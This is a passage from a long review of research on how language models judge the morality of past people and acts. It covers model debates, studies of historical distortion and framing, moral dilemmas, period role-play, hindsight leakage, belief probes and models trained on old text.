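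A better question is whether the model's judgment would hold without the consensus. For example, if support for same-sex marriage kept falling until it was back at 27 per cent, would the marriages then be wrong? A model that only repeats current opinion has no good basis for answering no, whereas one that has a reason for its view can give that reason and should be able to say what would show that it was a bad one.

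## What chat models say when asked about the past

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that gives chat models the same act with different dates and measures how their verdicts change. The only evidence is indirect. It covers what models say about judging the past in general, how they describe past people and events, and how they respond when something other than the date of an act changes.

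### Six models on a question of principle

The most direct statements come from two debates on the website of Opper, an AI vendor. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, several chat models choose from a fixed list of answers, give their reasons and read one another's. Both debates used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro. All six models somewhat agreed in one debate that historical figures should be judged "primarily within the context of their time", and somewhat disagreed in the other that they should be judged "primarily by modern ethical standards".

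These votes are at least consistent. A tendency to agree with whatever they read can't explain the result, because the models would then have agreed both times. A preference for mild answers might explain it, since every model's answer was exactly one step from "neutral".

The unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models influenced one another. Gemini initially fully disagreed with putting modern standards first. It joined the majority after reading Claude's argument that the word "primarily" leaves room for modern standards in second place. Claude took the agreement among the others as a sign that their position was "well-calibrated". Opper also published only one run of each debate, so it is unclear how often the same models would vote the same way.

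The models might have agreed even without reading one another, because they drew on the same commentary. Sonar Pro searches the web before it answers, and in the debate on modern standards it based its argument on three writers it found there. The other models gave no sources, but much of what they said is familiar from historians and newspaper columns, including the warning against presentism and the advice to separate studying people from celebrating them.

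Post-training may also favour this kind of answer, although the developers' published rules don't clearly call for it. OpenAI's example about slavery concerns present-day law, and its warning against judging other cultures too quickly concerns a present-day council. Neither example settles whether a model should treat a planter of 1760 as a violator of human rights or as a member of another culture. Anthropic relies more on Claude's own judgement, so its document makes an answer about Washington even harder to predict.

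None of the six models chose "neutral", although a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, often avoided taking a position on moral survey items. It may be easier to agree with a general principle about history than to say whether something was wrong.

### What the models mean by context

Opper's question was about judging people, but the models often answered about understanding them. Sonar Pro wrote that context comes first "for understanding", and Kimi called it the main framework for understanding past figures. GPT-5.4's answer put context first and moral judgement second. Butterfield and Bloch would have agreed with considering context first, and even Acton could have accepted that one should understand a pope before condemning him. A model can therefore choose context and still judge Washington entirely by present standards.

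Putting context first has odd results if taken literally. Suppose it means weighting period opinion at 0.6 and today's opinion at 0.4. With the invented figures for Virginia in 1776 used to tell the four rules apart, the slave purchase would score 0.50 and the interracial marriage 0.59, so the model would condemn the couple more severely than the man who bought a slave. It is unlikely that any of the six would endorse this ranking.

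The models' examples, such as slaveholders, empire-builders and people who opposed equality for women, are all people whose conduct many contemporaries accepted and most people now condemn. None is someone whose neighbours condemned an act that we now think harmless. In the models' answers, historical context seems to serve as an excuse that can reduce blame, not as a standard for what was wrong. This is close to what Archer and Matheson call Blame Relativism, although the models rarely distinguish the act from the person.

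GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude all then limited the excuse by noting that some people at the time recognised the injustice. Claude concluded that the moral knowledge was often available and that choosing the wrong side was "still a choice". This blames people by a standard of their own period. But the existence of critics does not show that a particular person had heard them. To show that Washington had, a model would have to mention evidence such as George Mason's letter of 1765, and none of the answers were that detailed.

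Some models also made exceptions for certain wrongs, which they judged regardless of historical context. Grok named genocide and unnecessary cruelty, while Kimi said that people could have known slavery and torture were wrong even in ancient times. Kimi gave no evidence for this claim, which conflicts with Rosen's example of an ancient slaveholder in a society where nobody had thought of objecting to slavery. If slavery is an exception, the principle that context comes first no longer covers the case that people argue about most.

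Grok's remarks on Jefferson show that the general principle settles little. In the debate on context, Grok said Jefferson lived when abolitionism was only beginning, which made outright modern condemnation "simplistic and ahistorical". In the debate on modern standards, it said his slaveholding was wrong even then and deserved modern criticism. Both could be true if the first remark is about the man and the second about the act, but Grok didn't make that distinction. The weakness of abolitionism is also a poor defence of Jefferson, who had condemned slavery himself.

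The strongest sign of doubt about present morality was an argument Claude credited to Kimi, that future generations will probably condemn some of what we do. Claude used it as a reason not to put modern standards first, but did not suggest which of today's moral views might be mistaken. The argument is common enough in human writing that a model could repeat it without applying it to anything.

### From principles to particular people

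Models sometimes judge much more firmly when asked about a specific dispute. *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes a model that presented the removal of a Confederate general's statue only as a step towards racial justice and equality. The model left out the view that the statue stood for Southern heritage and that removing it erased history. This looks like a judgement by present standards, though it is about honouring the general today rather than about what he did.

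The same work also describes a model being too gentle. Asked why an American museum holds some of the Benin Bronzes, the model emphasised that the museum had bought them and played down the fact that British forces had looted them in a colonial war. These examples show that a model can sound severe about one historical wrong and evasive about another, depending on the words that usually surround each subject. Each is a single illustration, so they aren't evidence of how often either happens.

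In a much larger study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) measured the attitudes implied when models describe real people. They gave 19 models the names of 3,991 politicians, activists and other politically relevant people, and asked for a description of each. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". This approach resembles ordinary use more than a questionnaire does, because the first request doesn't hint at a moral assessment.

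The results depended on who built the model and on the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Buyl and colleagues also found that American models answering in English gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

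"Today's norms" therefore have to be specified by place as well as date. Two models might each apply present standards consistently and still disagree because they learned different versions of the current consensus. The study can't show whether the models make allowances for when a person lived. It excluded anyone born before 1850 or dead before 1920, which rules out Washington and Jefferson, and it did not vary the period while keeping the rest of a person's story the same. It also tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

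### Facts, framing and verdicts

Several other studies examine how models narrate or interpret history rather than how they judge it morally. They are easy to mistake for studies of moral judgement because many of the events they cover involve terrible wrongs.

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) mainly measured factual accuracy. They collected 500 contested events from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries and wrote two short accounts of each, one based on mainstream scholarship and one giving a documented distortion. Five medium-sized models then wrote about the events in eleven formats, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts. Three other models judged whether each text was closer to the factual account or the distorted one.

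When the request was neutral, between 11 and 32 per cent of each model's texts failed this test. Few of the failing texts endorsed the distorted account outright. More often they gave both accounts equal standing, or omitted or softened the worst facts, as when a writer calls a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Museum labels, commemorative speeches, debate arguments and social media posts did worst, while fact checks and textbook passages did much better.

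This kind of softening can affect a moral verdict before anyone asks for one, because a reader told only that a population was displaced has less to condemn than one told it was murdered. If a model softened old events more than recent ones, a researcher might conclude that it judged people more leniently because they acted long ago, when it had left out what they did. Ortu and colleagues do not report results by the age of the event, but someone could sort their published data by decade to look for this pattern, although older and newer events also differ in how much people have written about them.

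Their scoring also treats balance differently from the study of the Confederate statue. A text loses marks under their scoring if it gives the factual and the distorted account equal weight, whereas the statue study counts it as a fault if a text gives only one side of the argument. The two approaches can be partly reconciled, because people may reasonably disagree about a monument but not about whether a massacre took place. In practice the line is less clear, because whether a statue stands for heritage depends partly on who put it up and why, which are questions of fact.

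The models were far less reliable when a prompt explicitly asked for the distorted version, and between 81 and 97 per cent of those texts failed the test. That is worrying for anyone who wants models to resist propaganda, but it is weak evidence of which account a model would give without such a request. It also gives researchers a reason to avoid leading questions, because if someone asks a model to defend Washington against unfair critics, the defence may only show that the model followed the request.

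Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, studied framing, meaning what an account emphasises and whose side it seems to take. They had GPT-4o retell each of 197 events from 2000 to early 2025 twice, once as someone directly affected and once as a more distant observer. In one event, the governor of Illinois commuted the death sentences of 167 prisoners. As a victim's relative, GPT-4o wrote that the decision had erased justice, and as a criminal justice advocate it praised the governor's moral courage.

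The voices of people directly affected scored higher on an automatic measure of exaggeration, averaging 0.458 against 0.384 for the observers. Lamia and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how likely the two accounts were to contradict each other. The estimate averaged only 0.07 but reached 0.83 for one event. The sharpest contradictions were mostly about military, political and moral matters. Some of this disagreement comes from the study's design, since a woman seeking an abortion and a campaigner against abortion would be expected to describe the end of *Roe v. Wade* differently.

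The study measures moral language, not the model's own verdict. When assigned different voices, GPT-4o called the same decision an injustice and an act of courage, and neither text shows which description it would use without an assigned voice. All the events are also too recent to reveal much about old moral norms.

In *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, Celli and Spathoulas (2025) asked three models and groups of three Italian students to place 106 decades, each with a short description, in a cycle of rise and decline. The decades came from places including ancient Rome, Mongol China and modern Europe. The study did not measure factual accuracy or moral judgment. With five labels to choose from, the models agreed with one another more than the students did, scoring 0.330 against 0.091 after allowing for chance. With three labels, the students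 agreed slightly more, at 0.253 against 0.228.

The models' advantage therefore depended on the task, and it nearly disappeared when everyone began from the same standard sequence of five labels. The models then scored 0.274 and the students 0.258. Agreement also doesn't make an interpretation correct, as the roundtables illustrate.

Celli and Spathoulas used one decade, China in the 1960s, to look for cultural bias. They considered "crisis" a Eurocentric label and "growth" the unbiased one, because according to both the theory behind the labels and Chinese historians, a new culture brought people together. All the students and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose "crisis" or "decline", while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "growth" or "rise".

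The instructions did not allow two crisis decades in a row, which is a simpler explanation for the models' answer. The models broke this rule three times and the students 11 times. A model that had labelled the 1950s a crisis would have had to call the 1960s growth, however it judged the Cultural Revolution. The description of the 1960s mentioned millions of people purged or persecuted, so students who called the decade a crisis may have been reacting morally to the suffering rather than applying a European view of China, and the label alone does not show which.

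### Changing the circumstances of an act

The closest controlled evidence comes from Sauter and Schirmer. Their full set for models had 302 dilemmas in which a rule such as "do not kill" conflicts with a reason to break it. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Without changing the available actions, they altered the dilemmas in up to three ways: spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family or friends.

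If a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 20 per cent of its answers to the original dilemma and 30 per cent after the change, the measured shift is 10 percentage points. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. All three changes made nearly every model more likely to break it, mostly by an average of 5 to 15 points.

Models that were strict about the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. A firm answer to one version of a case therefore doesn't show that a model would give the same answer if the circumstances changed. For example, a model might firmly condemn a slave purchase set in the present but judge it less harshly when it is set in 1776.

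Models and people also responded to different things. The 132 people in the survey shifted most when the victims were close to them, by 12 points, and least when the benefits were spelled out, by 8 points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally shifted less than their predecessors, but newer versions of some open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, shifted more. Results from one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

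A researcher could use the same design to study dates, but would need to add a control. Sauter and Schirmer did not test changes with no moral relevance, so some of the shift could come from merely adding a detail that seems to favour one option. In a historical version, the researcher could change the day of the week in some cases and the century in others. If both changes moved the verdict equally, the model would not be responding to history.

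Changing the date of an act also changes many other facts about it. Moving a slave purchase from today to 1776 makes it legal in Virginia and changes what the buyer is likely to have heard about slavery. Stating these facts separately would show which of them affect the model's verdict. Otherwise, a milder verdict could reflect the law, the buyer's ignorance or the age of the act.

Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could directly adjust how sensitive a small version of Llama 3.1 was to changes in a dilemma's circumstances. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on the original and altered dilemmas. Adding this difference to the model's activity made it respond more strongly to the altered circumstances, while subtracting it could cancel the response. These adjustments lowered the model's scores on tests of other abilities by one to three percentage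 points. If dates produce a similar difference in a model's internal activity, developers could make it more or less lenient towards the past, and they would have to decide how lenient it should be.

In these dilemmas the model chooses its own action, whereas the pupil's question about Washington requires it to judge what someone else did. A historical version would also have to require the model to judge someone else's action. If it instead offered a choice between "I buy the slave" and "I refuse" in Virginia in 1776, the model might answer as a modern assistant or as the planter it had been asked to imagine, and the two answers could be opposite.

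## What happens when a model plays a person of the past

Suppose a model says it was wrong to buy slaves in Virginia in 1776, but when told to answer as a planter of that year, it defends the purchase much as a planter would have. The model can apply either the modern standard or the planter's, so its first answer can't have come from ignorance of the planter's norms. A period persona therefore tests whether a model can apply a past norm, one of the harder steps on the ladder of tests, and a verdict in the model's own voice can't show that.

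A model playing the planter has to reproduce the moral views of his time on more than slavery. In the invented figures for Virginia, most free people accepted the slave purchase but condemned the interracial marriage and killing a traveller for his money. The model might make the planter indifferent to the killing if it had learned only that people used to be cruel, or have him condemn all three acts if it had learned only that they were strict.

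A model's failure to express the moral norms of the person it plays is harder to interpret than its success. The model may not know the norm, its knowledge of later events may influence the answer, or its post-training may make it less likely to express the norm. Researchers have mostly tested style and factual knowledge in such roles, so their results are only indirect evidence of how models handle moral norms.

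### Writing like 1914

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* compared three ways of getting a model to write like someone in the early twentieth century. For the cheapest, prompting, the researchers gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue in the same style. Because people are bad at dating short passages, the researchers trained a small language model to estimate when a text was published. Its estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the real books but in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations.

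The researchers then measured how far the two sets of estimated dates differed, with 0 meaning no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one example and 0.350 after twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, though its sentences often didn't form an argument. The third method, fine-tuning, trains a finished model further on a narrower set of texts. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about two thousand pairs of period passages.

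A text can have the style of 1914 without the opinions of the time, so the researchers also chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another explained beriberi, a disease that doctors often blamed on a fungus before they knew about vitamins. Some described places outside Europe, and such descriptions tended to generalise about race. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions and answers, and tested it on the rest.

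Experts judged 80 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914. For the two models that had only a prompt, the figures were 64 per cent for GPT-4o and 48 per cent for the ordinary GPT-4o-mini. In a harder test, other experts saw the real passage beside one answer from each model and had to pick out the real one. They chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 per cent.

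The prompted models probably did worse than their figures suggest. Up to a fifth of their answers contained remarks that nobody in 1914 could have written, such as that something was not yet known, and the raters did not count these as faults.

The results also don't separate attitudes from facts. The raters were specialists with doctorates, yet they found it hard to agree on "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?", which is close to asking what the moral norm was. The fine-tuned model's figure for attitudes alone could therefore be much lower than its overall 80 per cent.

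Fine-tuning for the expert tests took only about 200 passages and cost $29.50. A model can't learn much about the world of 1914 from so little text, and it had not trained on the test questions. GPT-4o-mini probably already had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it when only prompted. However, some of the improvement may be only in style, since a convincing manner can make a doubtful opinion seem authentic.

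### Speaking for one person in one decade

The same three researchers and four colleagues published *Chronologic* in September 2026. They had noticed that models asked for a "Victorian" opinion produce stiff remarks about propriety, as though everyone alive in 1876 had thought alike. In their test, they instead tell the model whom to imitate, for example an American fashion writer of the 1870s.

It contains 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers began with a random selection and excluded writers who are often quoted online, because a model might have memorised their work. To include neglected points of view, they then added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and works published in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. The correct answers nearly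 always come from the texts themselves.

One question is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist who wrote a history of the subject in 1922. Basu held that Indians had taken the lead and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. One of the wrong answers comes from a commission appointed by the British government of India in 1882, which gave Macaulay the credit. Both are authentic opinions from the period the test covers, so a model has to distinguish Basu's view from others of the time and can't succeed merely by sounding old.

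About two-fifths of the questions ask for a missing phrase or sentence, and just over a quarter test knowledge, inference, or the ability to decline a question that nobody could have answered at the time. The rest ask for a new passage in the voice of a particular writer or character. These come closest to playing a person of the past and are the hardest to mark. The chat model Claude Sonnet 5 judges each new passage by comparing it with real answers and with wrong ones of varying quality. The researchers set the scale so that the average real answer scores 90.

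| Scores out of 100 in *Chronologic* | Missing text | Writing in a role | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, told to imitate the wrong source | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |
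| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 |
| Talkie-1930, trained on pre-1931 text | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |

Scores for writing in a role rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 two years later, so the poor results for prompting in 2025 no longer reflect what current models can do. Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 on these questions, although it is newer. Claude models are missing from the table because they did the judging. Six human readers checked a sample of 90 pairs of answers and agreed with the automatic ranking 69 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

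When the researchers shuffled the descriptions, so that GPT-5.4 imitated the wrong source, its score for writing in a role fell by about 14 points. The model had evidently been using the description. But it still scored 54.3, so much of its usual score doesn't depend on getting the person right.

Moral attitudes come up in some of *Chronologic*'s writing tasks, but none of its eight question types is devoted to them. Examples include what an American Quaker periodical might have said in the 1860s about the treatment of Indians, and how young people in a novel speak to their parents. *Chronologic* doesn't score these items separately, so a model could do well overall and still misjudge the moral attitudes of the period.

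When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that even the newest models "overplay and caricature" the ways old prose departs from today's social norms. The models make women exaggeratedly pious and have characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have. A model that exaggerated moral views in the same way would portray a planter who never doubts slavery. Washington, who in 1786 hoped that Virginia would abolish slavery gradually, would then look like an anachronism. A researcher who relied on such a model would overestimate how much opinion has changed since.

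Models can often distinguish their own poor attempts from real passages. The researchers took passages that had scored below half marks and asked the models that wrote them to choose between each passage and the real one. Models that reason step by step before answering picked the real passage 71 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Much of what looks like ignorance of a period may therefore be difficulty in writing as someone who lived in it.

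### Facts, norms and hindsight

A person in 1776 didn't know how the argument over slavery would end, but any present-day model has been trained on text written after it ended. Developers of forecasting systems have a similar problem when they want to test a model on past events without letting it use the outcome. They often just tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 could follow an instruction to answer as if it were an earlier year. The instruction worked about 82.5 per cent of the time when a question asked directly about a fact that had since changed, such as who was president, and 70 per cent of the time when it asked what a word had meant before it acquired a new sense. It worked only 19.2 per cent of the time when a later event affected the answer but the question did not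 mention that event. For example, a model told that the year is 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. If it says 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic.

Models that reason before answering did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. Better prompts also help. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tested two recall-based prompts on three models, and both consistently beat asking for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains on the indirect questions.

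Moral hindsight is likely to be indirect. If a user asks a simulated Washington in 1786 about his slaves, without mentioning the Civil War, the model's knowledge of the war could still make him sound more certain that slavery was doomed than the real man was. Such leaks would be hard to prove, because people of the period also expressed foreboding about slavery, as Jefferson did when he wrote that he trembled for his country.

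Models can do well on plain facts with a simple instruction. In *If I Could Turn Back Time*, Bungum, Huang and Kashar (2025) told models to answer the thousand questions in a 1940 Norwegian quiz book as if it were still that year. One question asked which country was larger than the United States and Canada combined. The answer was the Soviet Union, though present-day Russia would be too small. The largest version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 85 per cent right, and the researchers expected it to beat most Norwegians living today. The smallest version got under 2 per cent.

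Several of the mistakes came from words whose use has changed. When asked for the country's strongest *fyr*, meaning a lighthouse, DeepSeek-R1 named a strongman, because the word can also mean a fellow. When asked for the most famous German writers at the start of "the last century", it named Rilke and George, who were active in the early 1900s. It should have answered from the viewpoint of 1940, when the last century was the nineteenth, and named Goethe and Schiller.

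Unlike a quiz question, the question of whether a married woman in Norway in 1940 ought to keep her job has no single correct answer, since the answer would depend on which Norwegians one asked. Even a fact about a rule is little evidence of the norm behind it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* includes an item on whether women could enter Olympic shooting events in 1956. A model may correctly answer that they could not, yet be unable to tell whether the shooters of the day, men or women, thought this fair.

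A model's knowledge of periods goes beyond dates and events. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity instead of prompting them, and report that the models' style, vocabulary and concepts shifted together towards a chosen era. They also found that the models arranged periods similarly in Chinese and English. Their summary of the results does not mention moral norms, but if these are among the concepts that shift, a model has learned something about moral change that an ordinary conversation might not bring out.

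### Playing a believer

A model that plays the planter convincingly might not believe what it says in the role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined whether a model's own representation of what is true changes when it plays a role. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated some on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The models played ten historical people, such as Charles Darwin and Machiavelli, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

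They read the model's internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers. They trained each probe on 800 true and 800 false statements to tell which kind the model was processing, then set the scale so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1.

The main test compared false statements that Darwin would have accepted with false statements on similar subjects that he would have rejected. For example, he would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, as most physicists of his day did. If playing Darwin changed what the model treated as true, the probe's score should rise towards 1 for the first set and stay near 0 for the second.

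Playing the character hardly raised the scores of the period's false beliefs. A prompt was enough to make the model identify itself as the character every time. Fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character made its outlook more convincing, but raised those scores by only 0.05. The role did have some effect, because these beliefs scored higher than false claims that the character would have rejected. They still scored well below the statements that both the character and modern readers accept.

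Sturgeon and colleagues also wrote a reply for the model that stated one of the character's false beliefs, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models stood by the false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time, but defended the character's true beliefs 65 per cent. The difference suggests that modern knowledge was still influencing what the characters said. Backing down might have been in character for Darwin, whose instructions describe him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, but modesty would have weakened the defence of true beliefs too.

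More intensive training had more effect. One method trains a model on a short description of the character's outlook and then on the model's own reflections in that role. After this training, Llama defended the period's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, and the probe scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12. It also became more likely to deny modern truths that the character could not have known or would have rejected. The largest change came from training on examples of harmful behaviour, such as bad medical advice, which makes a model harmful in general. This raised probe scores by 0.28 for false statements about historical evil, including denials of atrocities and endorsements of the people who committed them.

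These experiments concern factual belief. The instructions for writing the statements excluded religious and aesthetic opinions and anything still debatable, although they allowed "social/philosophical assumptions since overturned". The probes were trained on plain facts, and nobody has shown that a model represents "slavery is wrong" in the same way as "the Earth orbits the Sun". The claim that a model playing a planter still holds modern moral views is therefore an inference.

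The inference is easier to make about the planter's factual beliefs than about his moral ones. Defenders of slavery relied partly on factual claims, such as that Black people were less intelligent, and the experiments suggest that a model can voice these in a role while still treating them as false. The planter's conclusion that he was entitled to own people is a moral claim, which the model may not treat the same way. If it does, the model can perform the planter's morality without adopting it, and its usual verdict on slavery neither comes from ignorance of that morality nor shows that the model has no view of its own.

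### Why wrongdoers come out wrong

Post-training rewards models for being honest and considerate, but a model playing a slaveholder who justifies selling a child has to portray someone who is neither. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suspected that this training makes models poor at playing immoral characters. They chose 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave 18 chat models descriptions of the characters and scenes. Language models then scored each performance, taking off points wherever it didn't fit the character.

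The average score was 3.21 for moral heroes such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed good people and egoists. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top of a general leaderboard for chat models but 16th of the 18 models at playing villains. Yi and colleagues think the Claude models have had especially thorough safety training, so they take this result as support for their explanation.

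The evidence for that explanation is indirect, because all the ranked models had been through post-training, and isolating its effect would require testing the same models before that stage. Some of the results also fit the explanation badly. Negative traits lowered scores more on average than positive ones, but loyalty lowered heroes' scores by 3.43 points and cruelty lowered villains' by 3.33, although safety training does not discourage loyalty. Some brutal characters were easy for the models to play, including Francis Begbie, the violent bully in *Trainspotting*.

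The models didn't necessarily make villains nicer either. In one scene two ancient rulers try to outwit each other, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with threats and shoving, in which the characters were still malicious but no longer cunning. This resembles the caricature found in *Chronologic* more than a historical figure with softened opinions.

A planter also isn't a villain in this test's sense. He bought and sold people, but he may also have been a fond father and a generous neighbour who kept his word. Yi and colleagues would probably class many such men as flawed but good, and the models played characters of that kind almost as well as heroes. A planter is hard to play because the model has to make his view of slavery sound ordinary, as it did to his friends, and none of the fictional scenes were designed to test that.

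Softening appeared in an early chat app called Historical Figures, whose Nazi characters voiced regret for what they had done, according to press reports in 2023. Post-training might explain this, but so might the app's instructions to the underlying model, or the training text, which contains a great deal about the trials and memoirs of surviving Nazis. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, accepted a share of responsibility at Nuremberg, so regret would be anachronistic from a simulated Speer in 1942 but not in 1946. If an app gives its characters no date, users can't tell whether the regret is anachronistic. The example is also too old to show how current models behave.

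A model may misrepresent a period view because it lacks knowledge of it or because it is reluctant to voice it. To find out which, researchers could show the model a real planter's letter defending slavery and a version with added remorse, and ask which is authentic. If the model reliably picks the real letter but writes remorseful ones when it plays the planter, lack of knowledge isn't the cause. Testing the same model before and after post-training would then show whether post-training added the remorse.

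## Models built from old text as a record of past morals

When a present-day model plays a planter, hindsight can always affect its answers. Researchers can avoid most of this hindsight by using only text from the period. The older method is to measure how writers used particular words, and the newer one is to train language models on old books and newspapers.

### The company a word keeps

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, traced the moral standing of "slavery", "democracy" and thousands of other words from 1800 to 2000. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program gives to words according to the words around them. Two words that appear among similar neighbours get similar numbers, so "cruelty" should end up close to "brutality" and far from "teaspoon". The method has four steps:

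1. Take a separate set of vectors for each decade, based on books from that decade, and rotate the sets so that they line up.
2. Choose seed words whose moral character is already known. Xie and colleagues took theirs from a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into virtues and vices. They added an equal number of words that people find neither pleasant nor unpleasant.
3. Average the vectors of the virtue words in a given decade, and do the same for the vice words.
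4. Measure how far "slavery" lies from each average in that decade, and turn the two distances into a probability.

If v is the distance to the vice average and g the distance to the virtue average, the probability that a word belongs with the vices is

e^(−v) / (e^(−v) + e^(−g))

With invented distances of v = 1.0 and g = 1.2, the probability for "slavery" would be 0.55. If the distances in a later decade were 0.8 and 1.4, it would rise to 0.65. Xie and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to decide whether a word was related to morals, and which of ten narrower classes, such as fairness or subversion, fit it best.

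At the start of the nineteenth century, "slavery" sits on the border between virtue and vice. It drops around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War, and ends up well among the vices. "Democracy" moves the other way, starting as a threat to authority and ending as a kind of fairness. Both curves fit the familiar history, but the starting position of "slavery" has more than one possible explanation. Books by slaveholders and abolitionists could put the word on the border by pulling it in opposite directions, and so could books by people with no strong opinion. An average doesn't show whether a society was divided or indifferent, which is the point in dispute when someone claims that everybody accepted slavery.

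Words also change meaning. "Gay" has no moral relevance in these results until modern times, because it used to mean lively and came to refer to homosexuality only in the 1930s. Writers had condemned homosexuality under other names long before that, so the curve reflects a change in vocabulary. "Jew" is among the ten nouns that moved fastest towards moral relevance, and the method classifies it under degradation. This association could come from writers who abused Jews or writers who described the abuse, and the vectors don't distinguish the two.

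Xie and colleagues tested the method by leaving out each seed word in turn and having the method classify it as a virtue or a vice. It was right 90 per cent of the time for the 1990s and 89 per cent on average across all the decades, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also compared the calculated standing of words with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. The correlation was 0.43 for vectors made from Google's book collection and 0.38 for a smaller collection of American English, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Pleasantness is only a rough substitute for moral approval, since "dessert" is pleasant without being virtuous. They also found a visible correspondence between vectors from the 1990s and a 2013 survey in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, including abortion.

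The people in these checks were all modern, and the seed words came from a dictionary that psychologists published in 2009. The method therefore measures how a word's use shifted relative to a present-day list of virtues and vices. Its results may well match opinion in 1850 too, but none of the checks compares them with the views of people alive then.

### Nine centuries in 18 models

Researchers can put questions to a language model, which they can't do with a word vector. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made 18 historical models, a large one and a small one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They were worried about "value lock-in", in which models trained on today's opinions keep repeating them to users and so hold back moral change. They hoped future models could learn from history how moral views develop.

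Qiu and colleagues made the 18 models by further training Llama 3, a modern model, on text from one century at a time. Even the thirteenth-century version had already learned from the modern internet, so none of the 18 is historically bounded. Such training can make a model's prose sound old, but *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* reports that human evaluators could still tell a fine-tuned model's output from real historical text.

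The old text had also passed through a modern model, Mistral-7B, which Qiu and colleagues used to correct scanning errors and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. Translation replaces old moral terms with modern words, which can change their meaning a lot, as the case of heresy shows. The collection is also weighted toward legal documents, which make up more than two-thirds of it by the sizes Qiu and colleagues give. Some of the models may therefore have learned their century's morals mainly from lawyers and judges.

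To measure a model's values, Qiu and colleagues used 5,104 multiple-choice questions. In one, a student who has missed a graded assignment can either accept it or invent a family tragedy to tell the professor. They calculated how likely the model was to choose each answer under several wordings, then grouped the results into 19 dimensions, such as not deceiving people or respecting authority, to give each model a profile of 19 numbers. They compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions.

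They removed questions that required knowledge of a particular period, so that every model could answer. This makes the comparison fairer, but it probably favours general dilemmas about lying or loyalty over questions about specific practices such as slaveholding, where opinion has changed most.

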